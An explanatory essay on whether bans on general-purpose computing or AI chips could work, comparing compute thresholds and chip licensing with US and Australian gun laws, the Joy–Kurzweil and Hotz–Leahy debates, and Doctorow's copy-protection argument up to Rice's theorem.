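# Would a ban on general-purpose computing fail, and can AI be controlled like firearms?

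## The argument and what a ban could mean

A general-purpose computer, such as a phone, a laptop or a machine in a data center, can run any program, given enough time and memory. Developers need a great deal of computing power to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and some people who think such AI is dangerous want governments to restrict the most powerful computers or the chips inside them. A common objection is that this cannot work because AI is software that works by doing arithmetic, which every computer can do, so a government that wanted to stop one kind of program would have to monitor or cripple every computer. Supporters of restriction answer that governments already control guns, uranium and advanced chips, though imperfectly.

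In *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*, the AI researcher Togelius (2023) argues that an effective law would have to reach what people compute on their own phones and desktops, under a definition of AI that keeps changing. Present AI systems rely largely on gradient descent, which adjusts a model's numbers little by little to reduce its errors. The work consists of large matrix multiplications that any computer can perform. Researchers have also reached similar results by very different methods, so a law aimed at one method, or at models above a certain size, would only lead them to use another. Togelius doubts that AI threatens humanity at all, but he offers this argument as a reason against regulation even if the threat is real.

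Much of the argument rests on the inference from "any computer can do this" to "the state must watch every computer", and whether that inference holds depends on some facts about the machines.

### Computers, chips and models

A processor carries out a small set of simple instructions, such as fetching a number from memory, adding two numbers, comparing them, or jumping to another instruction depending on the result. A program is a sequence of these instructions, stored in memory like any other data, so a computer's owner can change what it does by loading different data. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one machine of this kind can imitate any other by reading a description of it. A designer therefore cannot build a computer that runs every program except an unwanted one, because the unwanted program is made of the same instructions as a spreadsheet. The designer can only add another program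 that checks for the unwanted one, an approach that the writer Cory Doctorow attacked in a well-known talk on copy protection.

Turing's result puts no limit on how long the imitation takes, and with AI the time matters a great deal. Developers make a model in one very large calculation, called training, which adjusts numbers, sometimes billions or more, until the model performs well. These numbers, called weights, make up the finished model, and anyone who has them can copy them as a file. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference. Both training and inference run fastest on AI chips, which are processors built for large parallel calculations. Many of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as chips for computer graphics, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. Analysts often measure the computing power of a stock of chips in "H100-equivalents",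 the number of Nvidia H100s, an AI chip introduced in 2022, that would provide the same power.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and researchers measure the size of a training run by the total FLOP it uses. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. *Small models, big threats* (2026) puts the prediction of 559 protein structures with AlphaFold at 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP, and one training run for an advertising recommendation engine at 10^18 to 10^19. The EU threshold is at least a million times higher than either. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so one chip at full speed would need about three centuries to reach 10^25, and ten thousand chips would need twelve days. A machine a hundred times slower than an H100 would need about thirty thousand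 years, but it could still do the computation in the sense that Togelius's argument requires.

Inference, or running a trained model, takes less computing power than training a leading one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for the price of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT. That price fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, halving about every three months. Hardware costs fell by only about 30 percent a year, so most of the drop must have come from elsewhere, presumably from smaller models and better software. A university without any AI chips cannot train a leading model, but it can run a small open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and run, on ordinary servers. The claim that AI "runs on any computer" is therefore close to true for modest finished models, though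 for now it is false for training the largest ones.

### What people mean by a ban

The word "ban" covers measures with little in common.

| Measure | What it would forbid or require | Who would feel it first |
|---|---|---|
| Outlawing programmable computers | No one may own a machine that runs programs of the owner's choosing | Everyone with a phone or laptop |
| Banning a class of chips | No one may make, sell or export processors above a set performance | Chipmakers and data centers |
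| Capping holdings | No single owner may hold more than a set number of AI chips | Operators of large clusters |
| Licensing and inspection | Owners may keep AI chips if they register them and admit inspectors | Operators and chip sellers |
| Limiting training runs | No developer may exceed a set total of FLOP without permission | The largest AI developers |
| Banning the release of weights | Developers may not publish certain finished models as files | Developers and those who download |

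Almost nobody proposes the first kind of ban in the table. Some online discussions describe phones that act only as terminals and programmers who need a license to write code, but these descriptions seem to be meant at least partly as warnings. The serious proposals are lower in the table. Licensing and inspection, the approach of a proposal called Plan A, leaves the chips legal. A know-your-customer rule is milder and requires sellers to establish who their buyers are and keep records.

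An argument against outlawing computers counts against a cap on how many AI chips one company may hold only if the cap would fail unless the government went on to outlaw computers. Togelius suggests the cap might fail in this way because developers might spread future training over many personal machines, or future methods might not need a single giant model. Either could happen, but these are forecasts about engineering, and measurements of how well training works over scattered machines would be far more useful for judging them than Turing's proof is.

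His point about substitution also applies more strongly to some measures than others. A law that named a particular network design, or counted a model's parameters, would encourage developers to switch designs. A limit on total FLOP applies to every design, but developers can get around it in other ways. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways, which Pistillo and Villalobos identified, to build a model of leading ability below a training threshold: fine-tune an existing smaller model, reuse components of existing models, expand an existing model, or spend extra computing at inference. The last adds no training FLOP. The European threshold attaches no duty to inference, and neither did a since-revoked American executive order that required reports above 10^26 FLOP. Both thresholds were written to trigger obligations without forbidding any training run.

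### Futility and backfire

The objection mixes two claims that need separate evidence. The futility claim is that a restriction will not stop what it is meant to stop. The backfire claim is that the restriction will leave people worse off than having no restriction would.

The distinction comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote a book about it, *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture based on the book's first chapter, Hirschman (1988) sorted the standard arguments against reform since the French Revolution into three types. The perversity thesis is that an attempt to push society in one direction will move it in the opposite one. Edmund Burke, for example, predicted in 1790 that the revolution in the name of liberty would end in an "ignoble oligarchy". The futility thesis is that the attempt will produce only superficial change.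 The jeopardy thesis is that the reform may be feasible and even desirable but endangers some earlier achievement. A claim that an AI ban would backfire can take the form of perversity or jeopardy. The ban might make dangerous AI more likely, or it might leave that danger unchanged and take away people's privacy.

Hirschman saw that the perversity and futility arguments are hard to combine, since a reform can hardly be sharply counterproductive and also have no effect. He thought this was why the two arguments generally came from different critics. But the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in The New York Review of Books that American opponents of gun control argue both that restrictions will increase violence and that they will have essentially no effect on it.

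The futility claim is that a restriction prevents almost no harm. The backfire claim is that the burden on people who comply, plus any new danger the restriction creates, outweighs the harm it prevents. If the restriction changes nobody's behavior, it creates almost no burden or danger, so it has not backfired. Both claims can be true if companies and universities obey while the people the restriction was aimed at carry on, because it then prevents almost no harm and may place a very large burden on those who comply. So anyone who makes both claims needs to explain who obeys and who does not.

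Togelius avoids the tension in another way, by applying the claims to different laws. He argues that a narrow law would be futile and a broad one ruinous. These claims are consistent, but the argument also requires that no law of intermediate breadth would prevent much harm without doing unacceptable damage. This assumption needs evidence more than any other part of the argument.

The objections could still be right. In *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, Sunstein (2022) found that evidence sometimes supports the three theses, but that they are often speculation. Hirschman ended his book by criticizing progressives, who he thought disregarded unintended consequences and never doubted their ability to control events. Supporters of chip controls make the same mistake if they dismiss smuggling.

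### Joy and Kurzweil

Two technologists had much of this argument in 2000. Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, including robots more intelligent than people, in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*. He argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas the new technologies would require only knowledge and their products could copy themselves. He judged defensive shields at least as dangerous as the things they would guard against. The only alternative he saw was to stop developing the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment. As precedent, he cited the American decision to give up biological weapons and the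 treaties that followed on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

Joy conceded several points to his later critics. He acknowledged that ideas, unlike uranium, do not have to be mined and can be copied freely. Because the new fields could not be separated into commercial and military work, inspectors would have to examine ordinary businesses on an unprecedented scale, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He called verification difficult but not unsolvable, and only outlined how it might work.

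In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000), the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, accepted the dangers but rejected the remedy. He replied that nanotechnology resulted from miniaturization throughout industry, so there was no central project to cancel. He argued that if governments abandoned such a broad field, the work would continue underground without ethics or regulation, and only the least responsible people would have the expertise. He later wrote that only a worldwide totalitarian system could enforce broad relinquishment, and that even this would probably fail, because underground work would favor destructive uses while responsible researchers lacked the tools to build defenses. His argument implies that, in the terms above, B is small and D is large.

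In his 2000 reply, Kurzweil predicted that a ban would drive technology underground, but he gave no example of this happening. The prediction is more plausible for some technologies than for others. Someone might hide work on a pathogen in a college laboratory, but ten thousand AI chips would be harder to hide because they fill a large building and draw megawatts of power.

Kurzweil did support some restrictions. He endorsed what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline against building machines that can replicate themselves in the natural environment, together with regulatory oversight and computer-assisted police surveillance. He wrote that he and Joy differed over the granularity of what to give up. Five years later, they agreed on a specific case. *A recipe for destruction* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005) condemned the American government for publishing the full genome of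 the 1918 influenza virus and called for international agreements to limit such publications. Kurzweil and Joy suggested that scientists with suitable security assurances could still have seen the sequence, but admitted that withdrawing it after publication would be like getting horses back into a barn. Kurzweil thought broad bans unworkable, but he still wanted to control this information before its release, even though information is the easiest kind of thing to copy.

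### Five questions

How far the objection applies to a given control depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Can a regulator separate the harmful use from the rest? A dual-use thing has both harmless and harmful uses. Joy thought that nuclear technology had divided reasonably well into civil and military work, which made it easier to monitor.

2. Is there a chokepoint, a scarce input with few suppliers, through which everyone who wants the product must go? Togelius grants that nuclear weapons have several, among them uranium ore and the centrifuges that enrich it, which only a few manufacturers make. A file that is already on the internet has none.

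3. How fast does the controlled thing become common? Threshold erosion is the process by which a fixed legal limit comes to cover ordinary machines, or to allow dangerous ones, as technology improves. Joy expected the machines of 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. At a steady rate of growth, a limit set in 2000 at a thousand times the power of a personal computer would have covered ordinary desktops by 2015. Better training methods erode a FLOP limit from the other side, since a dangerous model can then slip in under it.

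4. Do the people the rule aims at evade it, and at what cost? A smuggler who pays double and waits a year has evaded the rule, but the rule has also slowed him down. Evasion proves futility only where it is cheap.

5. What does the rule cost everyone else? The bill may include money, delay and privacy, and it may fall on people far from the danger. *The Open-Weight Paradox* makes this case for countries that cannot afford to train their own models and depend on weights that others release, while granting that the same release lets anyone strip out a model's safeguards.

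## How firearms are controlled, and whether the methods carry over to AI

### What gun laws act on

Americans own roughly 400 million guns, and American law mostly tries to control who gets one and to keep a record of sales. Manufacturers and importers need a federal license and must mark each gun with a serial number. Licensed dealers record every buyer. When police find a gun at a crime scene, federal agents can use the serial number to trace it from the maker to the dealer to the first retail buyer. The trace often ends there, because federal law does not require private owners to record resales, and a 1986 law forbids the federal government from building a national register of ordinary guns.

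The dealer also runs a background check. According to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*, the buyer fills in a form, the dealer submits it to the FBI, and the answer normally comes within minutes. If the FBI has not finished after three business days, the dealer may complete the sale. Federal law does not require private sellers to run these checks, although twenty-one states and the District of Columbia have extended them to most private handgun sales. *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies* (Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues, 2026) cites survey estimates that 28 to 43 percent of guns come from someone other than a licensed dealer.

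A purchase permit moves the check earlier, because the buyer must apply to the state, usually to a police agency, before buying a gun. According to County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws*, some states also require safety training, a test or periodic renewal. The federal government does not license gun owners.

In a buyback, the government pays people to hand in guns they already own. Buybacks matter most when the government has also banned those guns, because otherwise people mainly hand in ones they no longer want.

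### How well the laws work

The fifth and last scheduled edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*, a review by the American research organization RAND (2026), covers 18 types of law and draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition. RAND's researchers are now more confident that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce both gun homicides and homicides overall.

They are less sure about most other effects of gun laws. RAND grades the evidence that a given law affects a given outcome as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive. The Trace (2024), a news outlet that covers gun violence, reported that few pairings of law and outcome in the fourth edition rose above "inconclusive". The main reason, according to RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies*, is that there are only 50 states to compare and killings are rare enough for random variation to hide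 a real effect. An inconclusive grade is therefore weak evidence that a law does nothing.

Gun-rights advocates distrust RAND's gun policy project. Williams, in *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND's gun policy report*, argues that its findings were predictable because Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy he calls left-wing, has paid for the work since 2018. The funding is a good reason to check the methods, but RAND's many inconclusive grades are presumably not what a sponsor seeking a verdict against guns would have wanted.

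The evidence on permits includes a study of 48 states from 1976 through 2022 by Siegel (2024), in *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*. Simply ranking the states would mislead. In 2022 Idaho, with one of the gun laws that Siegel counted, had 2.2 gun homicides per 100,000 people, and Maryland, with 45 such laws, had 9.4. He therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which asks whether homicide changed more in a state after it passed a law than it did over the same years in states without that law. The model is

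ln(h) = β₁B + β₂P + β₃X + year effect + state effect + error

where h is the homicide rate in one state in one year. B is 1 if the state requires background checks on all sales but no permit, P is 1 if it requires a permit for every gun, and X stands for controls such as poverty and incarceration. The state effect absorbs whatever is permanently different about Idaho or Maryland, and the year effect absorbs whatever changed across the country. Because the model uses logarithms, e^β − 1 gives the proportional change that goes with each law.

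Permit laws were associated with 18.3 percent fewer gun homicides (95 percent confidence interval: 1.9 to 32.0 percent fewer). Background checks without permits were associated with 3.7 percent more, with an interval from 5.3 percent fewer to 13.6 percent more. Homicides without guns did not fall measurably in the permit states, so a general decline in violence is a less likely explanation. But only seven states had such permits, and in about half of them gun homicide trends already differed somewhat from the national trend before the law passed. The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* lists an estimate of 40 percent fewer gun homicides for Connecticut's 1995 permit law, and a smaller reduction when the researchers used difference-in-differences instead.

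Charbonneau and colleagues studied laws requiring background checks but not permits in Colorado, Delaware, Oregon, Vermont and Washington. They compared each state's crime rates after the law with a weighted average of other states whose earlier rates had followed a similar path, and found no clear gap. Gun robberies averaged 0.5 per 100,000 people above the comparison, with an interval from 9.7 below to 8.4 above. The average rate was around 30, so the result does not rule out a fall of nearly a third.

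Permits could plausibly do better for several reasons. Siegel points out that applicants usually have to appear before a law enforcement agency, and that permit offices search state records, which are more likely than the federal database to show domestic violence misdemeanors and restraining orders. Charbonneau and colleagues add that the number of checks changed little in Colorado, Delaware and Washington after those states extended them to private sales. Many private sellers may have kept selling without checks.

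Australia went further after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996. Its governments banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, tightened licensing and bought back about 650,000 guns. They collected another 68,727 handguns in 2003. Over 20 years, owners surrendered or police seized at least a million guns, about a third of the estimated national stock. Australia had 14 mass shootings in the 15 years before the reform. At that rate, there would have been about 19 more in the next 20 years, but there were no mass public shootings.

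Other gun deaths are harder to interpret because they were already falling. Gun suicides and gun homicides both fell at least twice as fast after the reform as before it, but the change for homicides could have been due to chance (p = 0.15). In *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*, Ramchand and Saunders judged the evidence strongest for fewer gun suicides, fewer mass shootings and fewer women killed.

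The Federalist (2025), a conservative American magazine, calls the usual before-and-after averages grossly misleading. *A critical Response to "How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality"* gives the most weight to a 2018 analysis by Gilmour and colleagues, who constructed controls for comparison and found that Australia's 1996 agreement had no measurable effect on gun suicide or homicide. However, the Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted their view that more comprehensive legal changes in 1991 had probably done more, and that the United States needed a broader set of gun controls than the 1996 package.

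Even if the favorable estimates are right, most of the harm would remain. The United States had about 21,000 gun homicides in 2021. An 18.3 percent cut across the whole country would prevent about 3,800 of them and leave more than 17,000. The actual reduction would be somewhat smaller because seven states already require permits. In December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney, and one of them held a license for his guns.

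More than half of American gun deaths are suicides, and according to RAND, household gun ownership is associated with 60 percent of the variation in suicide rates between states. A person in a crisis is unlikely to spend weeks trying to get around a permit requirement, so a modest obstacle may save a life. Gun laws seem to be especially effective with people who make little effort to evade them. Unlike a hostile government, a large AI company that could cause an accident through haste is in some ways a similar target for regulation, since it has an address and lawyers and would probably comply.

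### Machine guns

The United States has controlled machine guns, which keep firing while the trigger stays down, much more tightly than other guns. The National Firearms Act of 1934 made owners register them with the federal government and imposed a $200 tax each time someone made or transferred one. A Thompson submachine gun cost about $200, so the tax roughly doubled its price. Congress never adjusted the tax for inflation, which had made it a minor expense by the 1980s. This is an example of threshold erosion in dollars instead of computing power.

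In May 1986 Congress closed the register to new civilian machine guns. Private buyers can now get only the roughly 176,000 that owners had registered by then, and a military-style rifle from that stock sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Police forces and the military can still buy new machine guns.

Crime with the registered guns has been extremely rare. Accounts usually cite two murders since 1934, one of them by a police officer. Illegal machine guns were used more often, especially in the drug trade of the 1980s, but remained a small part of gun crime. The law is probably not the only reason, since a semi-automatic pistol, which fires once per pull of the trigger, was cheap, easy to get and good enough for most criminals. Control was also easier because there were few makers and few existing machine guns, hardly any lawful business depended on them, and turning an ordinary gun into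 a machine gun took some skill.

Conversion has since become easy. A conversion device, often called a switch, is a coin-sized part that fits on the back of a common pistol and lets it fire continuously. Federal law treats the part itself as a machine gun, so possessing an unregistered one is a serious crime. Sellers abroad have still shipped them for around $20, and people make them on 3D printers. The ATF, the federal firearms bureau, reported recovering 814 from 2012 through 2016 and 5,454 from 2017 through 2021. Some of the increase may come from police learning what to look for. But the devices have also been found after mass shootings, including one that killed six people in Sacramento in 2022.

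The controls on registered guns kept working, but tens of millions of ordinary pistols, which the 1934 law had left alone, could now be turned into machine guns with one cheap part. California responded in 2025 with a law that bars dealers from selling new pistols that convert easily, so a restriction on a rare weapon began to reach a common one. Togelius expects restrictions on computers to spread in the same way. The machine-gun case supports him on the direction, but the process took about ninety years.

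For AI, the equivalent of a conversion device would be anything that lets people do restricted work with unrestricted equipment. It might be software that trains a large model efficiently across scattered gaming computers, or a cheap way to add dangerous abilities to a model that anyone can download.

### What "controlling intelligence" would control

The programmer George Hotz compared AI with guns in a 2023 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*. He called the idea of giving intelligence only to good people "intelligence control" and said it was horrifying. But a government cannot seize or license intelligence itself. It would have to control published ideas, trained model weights or hardware, which differ from one another as much as they differ from guns.

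| | Gun | Gun design file | AI chip | Model weights | Published algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more copy | Hundreds of dollars | Almost nothing, but making the gun takes equipment and material | Tens of thousands of dollars for a leading chip, and only from an advanced factory | Almost nothing beyond storage and bandwidth | Nothing |
| Traceability | Serial number, usually as far as the first retail buyer | Very poor | Serial number; large clusters also need conspicuous buildings and power | Good on the developer's own servers, very poor after release | None |
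| Number of makers | Thousands of licensed firms in the United States | Anyone with design skill | A few leading designers and fewer advanced factories | Perhaps dozens for large models, but many people can modify them | Any researcher |
| Stock in circulation | About 400 million in the United States | Unknown, on sites in many countries | Millions, mostly in data centers | Countless copies of released models, few of unreleased ones | Everyone who has read it |
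| Lawful uses | Hunting, sport, self-defense, policing | Hobby gunmaking where legal, study | Science, business, graphics, most AI work | Almost any work with text, images or code | Almost any computing or research |
| Harm from one failure | Usually a few deaths, rarely dozens | One or more untraceable guns | Little from a single chip | Depends on the model; potentially very large, with no recall | None until someone supplies computing power and data |

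Serial numbers, licensed sellers and purchase permits would transfer most easily to AI chips. Chips have fewer makers than guns and become obsolete sooner. A well-kept rifle can last a century, so old rifles would stay in use for generations after a ban on new ones. An AI chip falls far behind newer models within several years, so a government that controlled new sales would fairly quickly control most of the useful stock, unless ordinary computers caught up with the old chips first.

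Buybacks and seizures make no sense for weights already on the internet, because taking one copy leaves the others in place. Before release, the developer may hold the only copies, and control then depends on the security of that company's servers. A published algorithm is even harder to control because doing so would require censorship, but the algorithm does nothing until someone runs it on enough hardware.

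Hotz's own business illustrates the difference between running a model and training one. He was taking orders for a $15,000 computer called the tinybox, which he said would perform almost 10^15 operations a second from a wall outlet and run the largest openly available model of the time. But like a single H100, it would need over three centuries to complete a training run at the European Union's threshold. He also planned a version for the garage, and joked that a household could draw as much electricity as an electric car charger without arousing suspicion. That is about 10,000 watts, compared with 1,500 from the outlet. If computing speed rose in proportion to power, the training run would still take nearly half a century.

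Unlike guns, chips can also be used from a distance. A commenter on the gun-rights site Shooting News Weekly observed that cloud companies rent processors by the second to anyone with a credit card, so a developer does not need to be near the machine. Renting makes access easier but, unlike a private gun sale, it also puts a company with billing records between the developer and the chips.

### Do AI controls repeat the errors of gun laws?

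That comment appeared under Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind*, which attacks proposals from the campaign group ControlAI, including a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence and a licensing system for advanced AI. The writer concedes that regulation might slow or stop AI development for a short time, because data centers are huge, use a great deal of electricity, and would be about as hard to hide as a large illegal gun factory or marijuana farm. But the writer expects that AI research will eventually fit in a basement, just as a phone now does the work of the first, enormous calculators, and that bans will then fail to stop it, as they have failed to stop 3D-printed guns.

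On this account, a ban would work for a while. The writer says the open question is how much time people have to prepare, and by that standard a control that gave them ten more years would be very useful. The article also proposes its own limits, such as keeping AI programs away from dams and power plants and capping the resources a program may use. Someone would have to monitor the computers to enforce that cap. The claim that gun permits are a known failure is even weaker, because permits are the gun law on which RAND has become more confident.

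The forecast that training costs will fall is harder to answer. Unlike a gun permit, a limit on computing power can become obsolete as the technology improves. If the cost of a dangerous training run fell by half every year, a run that cost $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in ten years, which thousands of firms and many individuals could afford. The limit would then have to cover far more people or be replaced.

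### "Only the trusted authorities"

Hotz's argument would apply even if controls worked. He told Fridman that he would respect someone who held that nobody should have powerful AI, just as he would respect someone who held that nobody should have guns, but he would not respect the view that "only the trusted authorities should have access". He asked who those authorities were, and said he worried more about whether an AI company's interests matched his own than about whether its machines would obey it.

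Hotz argues, roughly, that intelligence is dangerous in anyone's hands. If a small group has it, the group may be good or bad, and the people who seek power are disproportionately bad. Good people outnumber bad ones, so if everyone has it, most of the people who have it will be good. He concludes that wide distribution is safer than a monopoly, and said he would always choose anarchy over tyranny.

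The machine-gun law fits Hotz's complaint well. Since 1986, ordinary citizens have had to buy from a shrinking and very expensive stock, while police departments can order new guns. But most gun law follows none of the options that Hotz discusses. States that require permits let anyone who meets published conditions buy a gun, and applicants who think the police have refused them unfairly can usually appeal. This requires some trust in officials, but much less than a government monopoly on guns would. Hotz's objection is therefore strong against a plan that reserves advanced AI for a few companies and agencies, but much weaker against licenses open to everyone on equal terms.

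Later in 2023, in a debate with Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, Hotz supported a form of control. He opposed a fixed limit on the FLOP in a training run but favored capping the share of the world's computing power that any organization could hold, and suggested 20 percent. This would prevent the kind of monopoly he fears, but somebody would have to count the world's chips and establish who owned them, including through shell companies. The cap would also have to apply to government agencies, or it would create the trusted authority he objects to. Hotz may find such inspection acceptable because an inspector who can count chips is much less powerful than an owner who can use them all.

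### The good guy with an AI

Fridman suggested to Hotz that open access would let people with bad intentions do more damage. Hotz replied with the gun-rights slogan that the best defense against a bad guy with a gun is a good guy with a gun. He said he somewhat agreed with this about guns and agreed much more strongly about intelligence. He considered nuclear weapons different because one bomb does not defend against another. He said that if an intelligence agency sent thousands of bots to manipulate him, an AI on his own computer could recognize and filter out their messages, much as an ad blocker filters out ads.

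Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has made a similar case for a "balance of power" in AI. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute replied that nothing guarantees such a balance. Nuclear strategists spent careers looking for a stable arrangement between two main players, and wide release of advanced AI would create 8.3 billion players. Even if defenders eventually caught up, a period of severe attacks might come first. Wroe also noted that Zuckerberg exempted biological threats from his argument, which suggests that Zuckerberg does not expect good guys with AI to stop them.

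Hotz is probably right that good people outnumber bad ones, but he gives this too much weight. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,300 people worldwide, would use AI to attempt an attack, and defenders stop 99.9 percent of the attempts. About eight attacks would still succeed. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much damage each one does, and the size of the law-abiding majority matters only if it helps stop those eight.

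A helpful AI would protect people in some fields. A good spam filter protects its owner however many people send spam, and a programmer who repairs a flaw in widely used software can protect everyone who installs the update. A new pathogen is harder to defend against because the attacker has to succeed only once, while the defenders have to detect the outbreak, make a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people. A helpful AI at home does not make its owner immune. The slogan may therefore hold for manipulation and spam, and perhaps for much of computer security, but fail for biology. Wroe does not show that attack is easier in general. He accepts that defenders can keep pace if developers release new abilities cautiously, so his argument supports staged release better than permanent restriction.

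### When one failure is enough

The most serious difference between controlling guns and controlling AI is how much partial success helps. Gun deaths add up one at a time, so a law that prevents a fifth of them prevents a fifth of the harm. If a single AI system could cause a catastrophe for everyone, stopping a fifth of the dangerous projects might accomplish almost nothing.

How much partial control accomplishes depends on how many developers can build an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe. Suppose that n developers can, and that each independently has a chance p of causing one in any year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 percent and there are a thousand developers, the chance is over 99.99 percent. Halving the number of developers lowers it only to 99.3 percent and lengthens the average wait for the first catastrophe from about five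 weeks to ten. With ten developers, the chance is 9.6 percent, and halving their number lowers it to 4.9 percent and lengthens the average wait from ten years to twenty. Partial control therefore works nearly as well as gun control when only a few developers can build such a system, but it does almost nothing when many can.

Supporters of AI controls reply that the group is small, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips in one place. Leahy favored a temporary limit on training runs, but said in the debate that he thought more than a hundred actors already had enough computing power to "break the world" if they had the right software. If each of a hundred developers had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be 63 percent. If Leahy is right, limits on large training runs may not restrict many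 dangerous actors.

The calculation also assumes that all developers are equally careless. If nine careful developers each pose a yearly risk of 0.1 percent and a reckless one poses a risk of 10 percent, the total yearly risk is 10.8 percent. A control that stops five of the careful developers but misses the reckless one lowers the total only to 10.4 percent, and the world loses whatever good those five would have done. This is a version of Kurzweil's objection to broad bans. It is a reason to prefer a licensing system that screens for recklessness, as a gun permit office checks for a violent record, over a cap that only reduces the number of developers.

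Leahy pressed Hotz on the extreme case of a device that anyone could make from household tools and that would destroy everything, with no possible defense. Hotz answered that humanity would then be dead whatever it did. He thought only extraordinary tyranny could prevent such devices, and he would rather die than live under it. Leahy believed that large numbers of people could agree not to build them. Both thought a sudden leap to AI that accessible was unlikely. Hotz expected that a new algorithm might bring a tenfold advantage but not a millionfold one. Leahy could not rule out an algorithm that would let a cell phone run human-level AI.

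What hardware controls could do depends heavily on those numbers. A tenfold gain would cut a 10^25 FLOP training run from ten thousand H100s to a thousand for the same twelve days, which would still be a conspicuous installation. A millionfold gain would let a single H100 do the work in about three hours. Even without a sudden leap, training methods that became three times as efficient every year would reach a millionfold gain in a little under thirteen years.

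## Machines built to refuse one use: copy protection and 3D-printed guns

### Doctorow's argument

The best-known case against restricting what computers may run is Doctorow's (2011) talk *The Coming War on General Computation*, given at a hackers' congress in Berlin. He described the entertainment industry's fight against copying as a skirmish, and expected larger industries and governments to ask for computers that run every program except the ones that scare them.

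Doctorow began by explaining why requests to block one use of a machine sound reasonable. Lawmakers who know little engineering often write good technical rules, because a complex, specialized product can usually lose a feature and still do its job. A car without a hands-free phone is still a car. Nobody asks for a wheel that bank robbers cannot use, because a wheel is too simple and general to have a criminal feature to remove. Doctorow argued that a computer is like the wheel, since nobody knows how to make one that runs every program except those that somebody dislikes. Lawmakers see it as more like the car, with a spreadsheet feature and a game feature, so removing one sounds easy to them.

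Engineers can therefore only add software that checks for the unwanted program. This software has to override owners who want to run the program, and it has to hide or resist removal to keep them from deleting it. Doctorow called the result "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box".

His main example was Sony's music division, which put hidden software on six million audio CDs. The software installed itself on customers' computers, shut down programs that tried to copy the music, and made the operating system misreport which files were present. After a researcher exposed it in 2005, virus writers began using the same method to hide their own programs.

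Doctorow also expected the restrictions to fail. In his account, one expert finds a way around the lock and packages it as a program, which everyone else downloads. Lawmakers then conclude that the rule did not go far enough and add another. He argued that the restrictions are both futile and counterproductive, which is consistent because he described paying customers getting the spyware while people who make unauthorized copies continue as before. He said some future programs would frighten even him, but he thought a ban on them would be "wholly ineffective".

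### DVDs and the ban on circumvention

From 1996, film companies encrypted DVDs with a system called CSS. To get the secret keys, companies that made DVD players signed a license requiring their players to restrict copying. But every player had to contain a key to show the film. Doctorow described a growing list of problems that this creates for the seller, which has to stop users from saving the unlocked film or finding the key. Then it has to stop those who succeed from sharing the film, explaining how they did it, or publishing the key.

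Encryption could not solve these problems, so the industry turned to the law. A 1996 treaty of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, committed countries to act against people who break such locks. The United States did so in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Section 1201 of the act bans getting around a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and separately bans distributing tools for doing so.

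In October 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, and two anonymous collaborators released DeCSS, a small program that unlocked DVDs. It reportedly relied on a key that the maker of a software player had protected badly. Film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600* for posting the program, and a federal court ordered the magazine to take it down and stop linking to other copies. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice. By then people had printed the code on T-shirts. Free programs for copying DVDs can still be downloaded.

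Section 1201 worked much better against companies. In 2004 an American court stopped 321 Studios from selling DVD-copying software, which had been available in ordinary shops, and the firm closed. In 2009 another court blocked RealNetworks from selling a program that saved DVDs to a hard drive, even though the copies stayed locked. People could still copy films, but they had to go looking for the software. DVD sales kept growing for several years after DeCSS, so the lock's failure did not ruin the DVD business.

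The act also burdened people who were not pirating anything. In 2001 the computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues withdrew a conference paper on flaws in music locks after the record industry threatened legal action. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, for purposes such as repair and security research. These generally allow a person to break a lock but not to distribute tools for doing so.

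### What the mathematics rules out

Doctorow's claim has a mathematical part and a practical part. The mathematical part is Rice's theorem, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has such a property.

No checker can always tell whether a program will unlock a DVD. For any harmless program P, someone could write a new program that runs P silently and then unlocks a DVD. The new program unlocks the DVD exactly when P finishes, so a checker that always predicted this correctly would also reveal whether P finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine that for every program.

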